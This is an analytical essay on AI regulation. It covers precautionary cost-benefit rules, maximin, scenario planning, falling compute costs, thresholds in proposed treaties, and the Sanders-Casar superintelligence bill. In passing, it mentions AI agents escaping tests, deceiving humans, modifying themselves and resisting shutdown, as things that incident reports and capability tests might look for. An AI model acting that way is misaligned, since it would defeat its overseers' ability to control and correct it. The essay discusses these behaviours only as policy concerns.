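Even if precaution is justified, governments may be bad at it. Sunstein (2006) argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. He adds that politicians may delay without good reason when they must pay for a precaution now and its benefits lie in the distant future. For example, a minister who funds an AI testing laboratory has to find the money this year, and voters will not see the harm it prevents.

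American procedure may add to the neglect. Cost-benefit analysis has been central to federal rule-making since 1981, and a White House office reviews the analysis behind every significant regulation. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) explains that the standard techniques work when analysts can quantify the probability of a harm with reasonable confidence, but that the analysis is harder when they can't, a situation specialists call deep uncertainty. Decision science has no agreed method for uncertain catastrophes, so an agency may be tempted to leave them out of its calculations, which has the same effect as assuming that they can't happen.

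The *International AI Safety Report*, which scientists write for governments, calls a related problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act on thin evidence, they may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may arrive first. The dilemma is particularly difficult with AI because the evidence goes out of date so quickly. The report first appeared in January 2025 and needed two updates that autumn, before its second edition in February 2026, because AI was advancing too fast for an annual schedule, as Sarma and colleagues recount. A legislature that spends two years on a bill may be relying on tests of models that hardly anyone still uses.

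Acting early and waiting can each be a mistake, so the dilemma alone doesn't favour acting early. The case for precaution also requires comparing how bad each mistake would be.

### Putting numbers on the choice

A simple rule for comparing them is to restrict an activity if

p × r × L > c

where p is the probability of a catastrophe, r is the share of that probability which the measure removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and c is what the measure costs.

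In an example with invented numbers, a licensing scheme costs $100 billion, removes a tenth of the risk, and guards against a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The scheme is worth its cost if p, the probability of catastrophe, is above 1%. Even someone who is 98% sure that there will be no catastrophe should therefore support it, which is the main attraction of the precautionary argument and also the reason it makes critics nervous.

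Published estimates fall on both sides of 1%. Sarma and colleagues mention the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was below 1%, and the specialists' median was above it. But extinction would cost far more than $100 trillion, and a larger L lowers the break-even probability. If L is ten times as large, the break-even probability falls to 0.1%.

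Public argument tends to be about p, the probability of catastrophe, but r, the share of that risk the licence removes, matters just as much. If the licence removes only a hundredth of the risk, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 10%. Evidence about r is scarce. Sarma and colleagues observe that officials who read a forecast giving some event a 20% chance learn little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the risk would differ under different policies.

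The rule also treats the measure as harmless apart from its cost. But a licensing scheme could add risk of its own. It might leave society dependent on a few models with the same flaws, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, or it might hold back careful developers while careless ones carry on. If the measure adds a probability h of catastrophe, the rule becomes

(p × r − h) × L > c

With the other invented numbers unchanged, the scheme's net benefit comes out as follows.

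| Chance of catastrophe without the scheme | Scheme adds no risk | Scheme adds 0.2 percentage points | Scheme adds 0.5 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −$50 billion | −$250 billion | −$550 billion |
| 1% | 0 | −$200 billion | −$500 billion |
| 3% | +$200 billion | 0 | −$300 billion |
| 10% | +$900 billion | +$700 billion | +$400 billion |

At a 3% risk, an added danger of a fifth of a percentage point is enough to cancel the whole benefit. An effect that small would be hard to detect or rule out in advance. If the added danger h is larger than p × r, the scheme makes a catastrophe more likely and would be a bad idea even if it cost nothing.

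The same numbers can show the cost of waiting for proof. Suppose p is 3%, the scheme adds no risk, and research has an even chance of showing that the danger isn't real. If a fifth of the risk falls in the years before the answer arrives, waiting gives up $60 billion of expected protection, but its even chance of avoiding the scheme's $100 billion cost is worth $50 billion. Acting early is therefore better by $10 billion. If only a tenth of the risk falls in those years, waiting gives up $30 billion of protection and becomes the better choice. The case for acting before the evidence is in therefore depends heavily on how fast the danger could arrive compared with how fast research could settle whether it is real. This makes beliefs about the timing of AGI relevant, even though the case for precaution doesn't require AGI to be likely.

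These sums are too crude to base a policy on. They are mainly useful for showing what two people must disagree about if they disagree about the scheme.

### When nobody can supply the probability

Some people think there is no defensible value of p to put into the rule. One alternative that doesn't need p is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely each outcome is.

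Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, thinks the maximin rule is generally a terrible idea for regulation because it is more likely to reduce people's well-being than to increase it. Someone who lived by it would hardly ever get into a car. Sunstein still finds the rule attractive under certain conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then justify eliminating them anyway. His *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) emphasizes another condition, Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. If the worst case is also too disastrous to contemplate, maximin may be necessary.

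Sunstein considers the question open. At the start of *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he describes his concluding paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

AI seems to meet the condition about missing probabilities fairly well. But maximin works only if one option has a clearly better worst case. If governments leave developers alone, somebody might build a system that kills everyone. If governments enforce a worldwide ban through surveillance, they might create a permanent dictatorship, or leave a hostile state to build the system first. Maximin doesn't help someone who takes all these risks seriously, because the worst outcomes are about equally bad. It also gives no weight to the cures for diseases that people could lose by restricting AI. It is therefore most persuasive for measures that have no catastrophic worst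 case, such as paying for tests.

### Planning for several futures

Scenario analysis is a less drastic way to avoid relying on a single value of p. Sarma and colleagues compare it with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is, because it is plausible and would have severe consequences. Similarly, a government can describe several futures for AI, test each policy in all of them, and keep the policies that do tolerably well in each. It can then choose signposts, which are observable developments that would be a reason to change course.

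Another set of invented numbers shows how this differs from maximin. The table gives the total loss in billions of dollars, counting both the harm from AI and the cost of the policy.

| Policy | Dangerous AI by 2030 | Dangerous AI by 2050 | AI stays manageable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing yet | 10,000 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Build capacity for testing and emergencies | 6,000 | 500 | 20 |
| License every new general-purpose model | 4,500 | 2,300 | 2,000 |

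A government that followed maximin would choose licensing, because licensing's worst result, 4,500, is lower than that of either alternative. A government that wanted to avoid large mistakes in any future would instead build capacity, which is never more than 1,500 worse than the best choice for the future that arrives. Licensing is 2,000 worse than the best choice if AI stays manageable, and doing nothing is 5,500 worse if dangerous AI comes soon.

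Licensing has the lowest expected loss only for someone who puts the chance of dangerous AI by 2030 at about 55% or higher. Doing nothing is best only for someone at least 99% sure that AI will stay manageable. With these numbers, believing that AGI is near leads to the heavier control, while being uncertain leads to the lighter one. Different numbers could change this, but a similar pattern seems plausible whenever a light measure gives part of the protection and a more burdensome one gives more.

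Sarma and colleagues sort real policies in a similar way. They think governments should build technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends and forums for international coordination, whatever they believe about AGI. They think aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it isn't. They would also use different kinds of evidence to decide when different policies should take effect. Security measures should start once a dangerous ability exists, even if no product offers it yet. Help for workers can wait until jobs or wages visibly change, provided the government has already set up the programmes, which takes years.

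Signposts are the weakest part of the method. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their assumptions if, say, AI completes software projects lasting several weeks without help or substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they advise against tying a fixed response to such signs. AI has already passed professional examinations, and tests meant to challenge it for years soon became too easy, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Their caution is sensible, since people will argue about what a milestone means, but it also leaves governments free to do nothing each time. A reasonable compromise might be to require officials to reconsider a policy publicly by a set date once a signpost is reached.

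The method has other gaps. Planners who avoid naming a probability still have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and that is a rough judgement of probability. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that present investment and progress will continue, and they don't develop a scenario in which AI stagnates. This omission is significant because heavy controls would look most wasteful in that scenario. Planners also can't rely on the best forecasters to choose their scenarios, because AGI hasn't arrived and nobody has a track record of predicting it. In one analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

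Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth in transistors per chip became a target for the whole industry. A government that plans publicly for AGI by 2030 could likewise encourage companies to race towards it. If AGI arrived within a few years, as some company leaders expect, many of the preparations would not be ready in time.

### Numbers with nothing behind them

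Narayanan and Kapoor object to the first step in calculations like these, which is estimating the probability of a catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. A catastrophe caused by AI has no comparable past cases (a "reference class" in statistics) and no precise model. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates can differ by a factor of ten or a hundred. They add that the other inputs are just as uncertain, including whether a given restriction would raise or lower the risk.

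A defender of precaution can reply that governments have to choose anyway. Leaving AI alone makes sense only if the expected loss is small enough to accept, so an official who refuses to estimate p is still relying on a view about it. The official only has to judge whether p is above or below the break-even value of 1%, which is easier than forecasting it. That reply works when all the reasonable estimates are on the same side of 1%, but here they fall on both sides, so the choice depends on whose judgement the government trusts.

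The objection is therefore strong against expensive measures whose value depends on the exact figure, but weak against cheap ones. Assuming the same invented loss, a testing programme that cost $1 billion and removed a hundredth of the risk would break even if the risk were 0.1%, and claiming that the risk is lower than that would require a good deal of confidence.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

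Alarmingly, the rule lets L be as large as anyone likes. If someone counts all the people who might ever live, and so values the loss at a thousand times the earlier figure, the licensing scheme passes at a probability of 0.001%. At that point almost any restriction passes, even a ban on translation apps, as long as someone can describe a barely possible scenario in which it helps.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades his victim to hand over a wallet by promising an astronomical reward. The victim doubts the promise, but the reward is so large that even a minute chance of it seems worth the money. In *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel complains that some advocates of AI regulation use the end of humanity in this way to shut down debate about costs. He recommends that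 officials rely less on the calculation and ask for empirical evidence that the problem exists and proof that the proposed solution would work. If the argument meets those demands, he accepts that there may be legitimate reasons to spend a great deal.

Most defenders of precaution would say that their argument doesn't rely on a tiny chance of a huge loss, because a risk of 3% isn't tiny. People insure their homes against fires that are much less likely. This is a fair answer from anyone whose estimate really is a few per cent, but not from someone who gives that estimate and then, when challenged, says that even one in a million would be enough to justify precaution.

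Broughel's demand for evidence of the problem faces the evidence dilemma. If the danger is an irreversible catastrophe, the only conclusive proof would be the catastrophe itself. He presumes there would be early signs, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 may be one, though a break-in is far less severe than an extinction. His demand for evidence about the solution is much harder to avoid. Someone who can't explain why a measure would reduce the risk has no value of r to put into the rule, however large L is.

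### Precaution against precaution

In its strongest form, the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk. Sunstein describes this version in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) as requiring governments to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he argues that nobody can follow it consistently. Every option, including doing nothing, carries risks, so a government that tried to guard against all of them would have to forbid every option.

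Broughel illustrates this with golden rice, which scientists engineered to supply beta-carotene to people who lack vitamin A. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years. Repealing the rules afterwards doesn't help anyone who went blind or died in the meantime. This weakens the earlier argument that legislators can always correct an unnecessary rule, because the rule's effects may be as permanent as those of a leaked model.

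Broughel bases his view that resilience should be the default on a table of eight possible cases, but the table gives little guidance on what to do if AGI is dangerous. The cases differ in whether AGI is feasible, how dangerous it would be and whether a solution is achievable. Resilience is clearly the better strategy in four of them and prevention in none. In two of those four, AGI is impossible or harmless, and in the other two he assumes that no solution is achievable. The table leaves the choice open in the remaining four, where AGI is dangerous and something can be done about it.

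He also accepts precaution for risks that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. For example, he considers it reasonable to restrict access by law to AI software that would probably give people easy ways to produce dangerous pathogens.

The usual reply is to defend a weaker principle. Sunstein thinks it is sensible to say that a lack of decisive evidence isn't a reason to refuse to regulate. This doesn't tell a government when to act, but it stops a company from defeating every proposal by pointing out that nobody has proved the harm. With the term h in the calculation, the government also has to count the dangers of acting along with the dangers of waiting. The result is an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits that gives rare events more attention than usual, which is much easier to defend than a precautionary principle.

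### Vivid stories

A scenario can also mislead people because it is a good story. Each detail added to an account of how AI escapes control makes the account easier to imagine but less likely, because more things have to happen as described. Officials who have spent a day working through one such scenario may overestimate its probability.

The harms of regulation are hard to picture. Sarma and colleagues point out that if AI causes a disaster, everyone will see who failed to prepare, whereas nobody can count the innovations a bad rule prevented. Small firms may struggle with compliance costs that large ones can absorb, and researchers may quietly choose other subjects. If officials respond to what they can picture, they will give these harms too little weight.

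Planners can reduce the problem by also writing some dull scenarios, including one in which AI improves slowly and the most important event is the passage of a badly drafted law. They should probably keep the frightening scenarios too, since a pandemic that closed the world's schools would have seemed lurid before 2020. Sarma and colleagues also warn against the opposite habit of planning for whichever future seems comfortable.

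### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on forecasts

Most of these disputes won't end soon, so it would help if people could agree on some policies without settling them. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose a way for people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about future advanced AI to do this. They borrow the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which the parties agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Such an agreement suits an urgent practical matter where the underlying disagreement looks intractable. Stix and Maas give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what these agreements have made possible.

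Stix and Maas worry that policymakers will treat a divided field as a set of rival interest groups and ignore it. They cite three historical cases. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between two leading figures in nanotechnology became a caricature of the field, and its members missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems stayed largely agreed on their policy goals and helped to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Three cases can't show that unity made the difference. But the missile example suggests that people need to agree on fairly specific policies, which is harder than agreeing that AI should be safe.

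The measures most likely to attract that kind of agreement also do tolerably well in every scenario. They include government teams that can test AI systems and have access to the most capable models before release, reporting of serious incidents, and programmes to support people who lose their jobs. The precautionary argument supports these measures even at low probabilities, because their burdens are small compared with the possible loss. To justify licences for every new model or a ban on open weights on the same grounds, someone must accept a higher probability, have reason to think the measure would work, and doubt that it would do much harm of its own.

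Almost nothing on the shorter list affects everyday uses, as long as the teams that test models can't also block their release. Restrictions on help with pathogens come closer to doing so, because a model might refuse to answer a student's innocent question about viruses.

Incident reporting could reach further than it first appears because two groups want it for different reasons. People who worry about advanced AI want reports when an agent escapes from a test, while those who worry about present harms want them when a screening tool rejects applicants unfairly. If legislators satisfy both groups, an employer that uses a screening tool will have forms to fill in, most of them because of the second group's concerns about hiring.

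## Whether limits on the most powerful systems can be kept off ordinary ones

Supporters of strict limits usually answer the charge of overreach by saying that few companies can train the most powerful models, so a law could bind those companies tightly and leave everybody else alone. Their description of the industry is fair today, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. Whether the law would stay narrow depends mainly on what triggers it.

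### What the main proposals would forbid

None of the main proposals had become law by early December 2026, so their effect on everyday uses is still a matter of interpretation.

In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prohibit runaway progress towards superintelligence but manage the powerful general systems that people already have. He would impose the prohibition by international agreement, because a developer could escape a national ban by moving. He expects managing existing systems to involve many grey areas. He proposes caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a system. Below the caps, his strictest rules would apply to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so a capable but narrow tool would face lighter ones.

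The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also require monitoring of any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which a university department might own.

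Amodei asks for less in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September 2026 essay whose call for safeguards Trump rejected. According to the news agency ANI, he wants outside evaluators to work within the leading companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

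The most sweeping bill in Congress, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sanders introduced an earlier bill in March that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026).

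| Proposal | Trigger | Who it covers | What happens to an ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's caps | Computation used in training, and speed of running | Owners and users of large clusters of AI chips | Continues below the caps |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, large chip clusters, some AI research | Developers, chip owners and researchers in the countries that join | Existing models keep running, but much better ones mostly don't arrive |
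| Amodei's steps | Being at the frontier, with no fixed threshold | At first, leading companies that volunteer | Continues, though the next version may come later |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | What the system is able to do | Anyone who develops or deploys such a system | Depends on how regulators read the definitions |
| Sanders's data-centre bill | Construction | Whoever builds data centres | Stays legal, but may become slower or dearer as demand grows |

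A severe limit on developers can therefore take little away from someone who is already using AI. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley whom Common Dreams quotes, wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and society to "adapt to the revolutionary tech we already have". A clerk who drafts a housing association's letters with AI would notice no change for a while. A blind person waiting for more reliable descriptions of photographs would miss out on that improvement but keep the tools they already had.

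The data-centre bill is the least targeted of the five, because companies train frontier models and run everyday AI in the same kind of building, and a ban on construction would affect both. Belief in AGI is also only part of the motive, since the bill cites warnings about superintelligence alongside worries about working families, privacy and civil rights.

Aguirre's caps depend on controls built into the chips. Many phones already have hardware that lets them run only approved operating systems, and Aguirre would put similar features into specialized AI chips. One feature would let a chip connect only to other chips on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster. This would affect ordinary uses fairly little, because many of them need only a small cluster. Another feature would license a certain amount of computation and then require new permission, so an authority could turn off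 a model by refusing permission. The same chips may also serve a translation website, and the authority could turn that off too. The authority might never want to do this, but a treaty would need to forbid it explicitly.

A law that applies only to the most powerful systems can also impose duties on many kinds of people and companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington think tank, notes that California's unsuccessful 2024 bill would have imposed obligations on developers, companies that supply computing power, and even auditors.

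### Why Hanson expects the limits to spread

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that limits on the most powerful systems would stay narrow. In a September 2026 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he accepts that most advocates want to regulate only a small number of identifiable companies for now. But he estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the past four years, with a range of 3 to 30, so more companies and countries can afford AI of a given power each year. To keep controlling AI of that power, a regulator would have to watch more of them and eventually look beyond specialized chips and data centres to other hardware.

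Narayanan and Kapoor also point to falling costs, but they mostly worry that people will evade the rules. The regulator Hanson describes has to cover more people even if everyone obeys.

He also sees no natural line between AI and other software. A law could describe the structures that today's leading systems share, but systems with different structures might work just as well. If the law instead covered anything that gives people powerful help, it could cover most software. Regulatory agencies often widen their scope even when technology and public opinion don't change, and he sees a real risk that an AI agency would end up overseeing most software and computers.

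The argument about software is weaker than the argument about cost. Laws often set thresholds on continuous quantities, as speed limits do, and a threshold far above ordinary practice can be somewhat arbitrary without bothering many people. No accounting program takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The arbitrariness becomes a problem when the threshold has to drop to the level of ordinary software, so the software argument depends on the cost argument.

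Hanson expects the rules to last, too. He thinks the word "pause" is misleading because nobody seems close to a dramatic improvement in controlling AI, so regulators could stay worried for a very long time. He adds that people mostly learn to control things by working with examples of them, which they can't do if the examples don't exist. One reader replied that haste makes companies careless, and that nearly half the risk of an unregulated race comes from foolish mistakes. If so, a pause could help even without new insights, by giving developers time to apply the safety methods they already know. Researchers could also keep studying existing models, though they might learn little from these about much stronger ones.

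### How fast the cost falls

Hanson measures the cost of answering questions, which is the cost of using a model. Most of the proposed limits concern training, and the cost of training falls at a rate of its own. If a capability takes C₀ operations to train today, and the computation it needs falls by a factor of g every year, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

If g is 3, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need about 4 × 10²³ in five years, a reduction by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If g is 6, the requirement will fall by a factor of 7,776, to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The last column of the table is based on an assumed training cost of $100 million today and a constant price of computation.

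| g | FLOP needed after one year | After three years | After five years | Cost after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.3 million |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²³ | $410,000 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² | $13,000 |

Training is still a project for a company or a government at $5 million, but a determined hobbyist could afford it at $13,000. Computation gets cheaper as chips improve, so the real costs would probably be lower.

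Estimates of g are too uncertain to rule out either possibility. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3, so a value of 6 is slightly above the interval. They measured how well models predict text, and the computation needed to train a model that writes software or plans an attack may fall at a quite different rate.

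The rate may also be lower for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many of the gains depend on scale, and that progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed. If so, the newcomers Hanson expects would arrive later than an average value of g suggests.

Policy could change g as well. The leading companies do much of the research that makes training cheaper, and smaller companies can train their models on the answers of stronger ones. A law that held the leaders back would probably slow both the research and the smaller companies' progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would also ban some of the research itself. This would protect its cap, but its treaty would then restrict researchers as well as companies with huge data centres.

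The cost of answering questions seems to fall faster. At Hanson's central rate of tenfold a year, a question that costs $100 to answer today would cost a tenth of a cent in five years. At the slow end of his range it would cost 41 cents, and at the fast end less than a thousandth of a cent. Better chips and more competition can lower this price even if training takes just as much compute, so his tenfold rate doesn't belong in the formula for training. Using it there would give 10²¹ FLOP after five years, a thirteenth of the figure for g = 6.

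Cheaper training increases the number of developers a government has to watch, while cheaper answers increase the number of users. People can use a powerful model without training one if a company sells access or has published the parameters. A rule about who may use a given capability would therefore affect ordinary people sooner than a rule about who may train a model that has it.

### What each trigger catches after five years

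Suppose a law aimed at models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP takes effect today, and the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, reaching about 10²⁹ FLOP in five years. The law could set a fixed threshold for compute, set one for capability, or cover only the leading systems at any given time, defined here as those trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute.

| Trigger | What it catches after five years | What it misses |
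|---|---|---|
| Fixed computation | Every run above 10²⁶ FLOP, including runs a thousandth the size of the largest | Models as capable as those it first caught, if they took less computation to train |
| Fixed capability | Every model as capable as those it first caught, down to runs of 4 × 10²³ FLOP (g = 3) or 1.3 × 10²² (g = 6) | Only models below that capability |
| Leading systems only | Runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP | Everything that was at the frontier when the law began |

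A fixed computation threshold fails in two ways. Developers become able to produce the ability that worried legislators with too little computation to reach the threshold. At g = 3, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP achieves what would take 2.4 × 10²⁸ today, and mid-sized companies that legislators were never concerned about cross the threshold. An agency could adjust the threshold, but it would have to lower it to keep covering the dangerous ability and raise it to exempt the mid-sized companies.

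KSL's 2024 article *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* reports that people who wrote such thresholds have admitted the thresholds are an imperfect starting point. It also quotes the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who asked what would happen if curing cancer turned out to require a model of 10²⁶ FLOP. His question is a good objection to a ban, because a count of operations doesn't show what a model is for. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to test the model and publish the results.

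A strict cap delays a given ability for longer than a loose one does, but not indefinitely. The treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundredth of the compute used for today's 10²⁶ FLOP models, but a developer could match those models under the cap after about 4.2 years at g = 3, or 2.6 years at g = 6. The cap's weakening over time is probably the best explanation for the treaty's limits on research.

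Hanson's objection applies to laws triggered by a fixed level of capability. If that level never changes, a small firm that makes a translation tool will eventually need the permission that only the largest companies needed before. The fourth link in the critics' chain, from controls on general systems to burdens on ordinary applications, is strongest for such laws.

A rule that applies only to the leading systems affects everyday uses least. It would not affect a company that writes letters with a model that meets the standard of five years ago. It could still delay products that switch to each new frontier model as soon as they can.

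Hanson thinks this kind of rule might make sense if only the most powerful systems could escape control, since more powerful AIs might restrain weaker ones. But he argues that its scope would still grow quickly if it held the leaders back. If a pause froze the frontier at today's 10²⁶ standard, a rival who can afford a hundredth of the leaders' computation would catch up in 4.2 years at g = 3, or 2.6 years at g = 6, and would then have a leading system as well. Rivals with a thousandth would follow. Even a rule that only managed who could build such systems would soon need to bind many countries, which he thinks would in effect require a world government. So far the world has mostly given global regulators only the power to scold and nudge.

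This answer works well against a long pause but less well against lighter rules. If leading companies have to admit evaluators and report incidents but may keep improving their models, the frontier moves on and the group at the front need not grow much. The more a rule holds back the leaders, the more people it eventually has to cover, so the answer applies more strongly to Aguirre's caps and the proposed treaty, which are meant to stop the frontier from advancing.

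### Letting old rules lapse

Supporters of a moving trigger can reply that nobody has to regulate an old capability forever. Defenders get time to prepare between when a leading company first reaches a capability and when almost anyone can. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). If a new model is good at finding flaws in software, banks and hospitals can use it to repair their systems before criminals have anything similar, and the restriction on that capability can then end.

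The rate g also determines how long the interval lasts. If the criminals can buy a hundredth as much computation as the leader and have to train their own model, the hospital has 4.2 years at g = 3 and 2.6 years at g = 6. A hospital that takes three years to replace its software would finish in time at g = 3 but not at g = 6. If somebody publishes the parameters of a leading model, the interval ends that day.

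People can adapt to some threats faster than others. They can improve an email filter in weeks, but developing a vaccine against an engineered virus takes longer, and vaccinating everyone takes longer still. A rule on AI help with pathogens might therefore need to last for decades, while a rule on hacking tools could lapse sooner. The pathogen rule would be a fixed-capability rule, and Hanson is right that it would cover more systems every year. It would still have little effect on most people, because few everyday tasks involve anything close to designing a virus.

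Hanson observes that agencies widen their scope, which is a reason to make the limits lapse automatically. A law's duties could stop applying to a capability once models with that capability had been public for three years, unless the agency published its reasons for an extension. The agency would then have to justify keeping its powers each time. It could still extend everything out of habit, as legislatures have done with some emergency powers.

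### Defining AGI in a law

A law that bans AGI or superintelligence has to define what it bans, unlike a law based on counting computing operations or ranking models by size. Sanders and Casar have described their ban in more than one way.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks is what people usually mean by AGI, so under this wording the bill would also ban AGI. Their press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses a narrower definition, under which the AI must exceed human performance across most domains. Both definitions also cover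 AI that could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the government.

The choice between "match" and "exceed" could decide whether the ban applies to a product already on sale. Sanders announced his plan the day OpenAI released its model Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A prosecutor could use that remark as evidence if the law banned systems that match human performance, but it would be much weaker evidence if the law banned only systems that exceed human performance across most domains.

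Either wording leaves a court to decide which people the AI has to match and at which tasks. The choice of tasks matters because computers have beaten everyone at arithmetic for decades. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to determine when improvement across enough abilities becomes unacceptable. A ban that used Metaculus's fairly low bar for AGI could easily start to apply years earlier than one that used the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding bar.

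The bill also bans systems with what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. A report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, adds the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. It says an adviser who helped draft the bill described the aim as preventing AI from improving itself.

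Critics think these traits describe products that people use now. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) bases this claim on the sponsors' own statements. According to TRT Haber, Caleb Max, head of a group that favours business-friendly AI laws, told reporters that some executives might say they had already passed the bill's threshold, which would make the bill a ban on AI in practice.

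The charge is plausible for deception. If deceiving humans includes writing a convincing lie for a novelist, which any capable chatbot can do, the ban covers nearly every chatbot. It covers far fewer if deception means hiding forbidden actions from the developer. The critics' case is weaker if they assume that regulators would choose the broadest reading. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that it wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, though it could delay more powerful ones. The new department could also order a company to modify a system or disconnect it from the internet, so a product with a forbidden trait might not have to be withdrawn.

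But companies would have to guess how regulators would read the law, and a wrong guess could bring the prison terms or the "corporate death penalty" that Sanders and Casar threaten. A cautious company might withdraw a harmless product that came close to what the law forbids. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and Max called these penalties badly defined and probably unconstitutional.

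ControlAI, a group that campaigns for safeguards, defends the definition's clause about overpowering the federal government. It says the clause targets the kind of AI that could cause extinction, without requiring legislators to predict how such a system would work. The clause does spare ordinary AI, because nobody could seriously claim that a letter-writing tool can overpower the government. But it is hard to prove that a more capable system falls under it. An inspector can't let the system try, and would have to infer its abilities from smaller tests, such as whether it can break into a simulated network or resist being shut down.

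Arms control is easier because it can rely on physical quantities. Nuclear inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and export guidelines single out missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These figures stay useful because physics doesn't change. The closest equivalents for AI are the amount of computation used in training and scores on tests of dangerous abilities. A law that uses these measures instead of defining AGI is much clearer, but it needs regular revision as training gets cheaper and the tests get easier.

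Some sympathetic critics would rather avoid defining AGI. Kevin Frazier, who teaches law at the University of Texas, praised the sponsors' urgency but said they had overlooked other ways to prevent harm, such as independent bodies that check the leading companies' safety practices. Such a body could examine how a company tests a model without first deciding whether the model is AGI.

The bill is unlikely to pass, as the Los Angeles Times reported when its sponsors released it. It was still in committee in November, and Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January. If he does, he could better protect ordinary uses from its limits by exempting models released before the law takes effect and by naming narrow applications that it doesn't cover. The exemption for existing models would protect today's chatbots, but it would cover fewer products each year as they moved to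 newer models.

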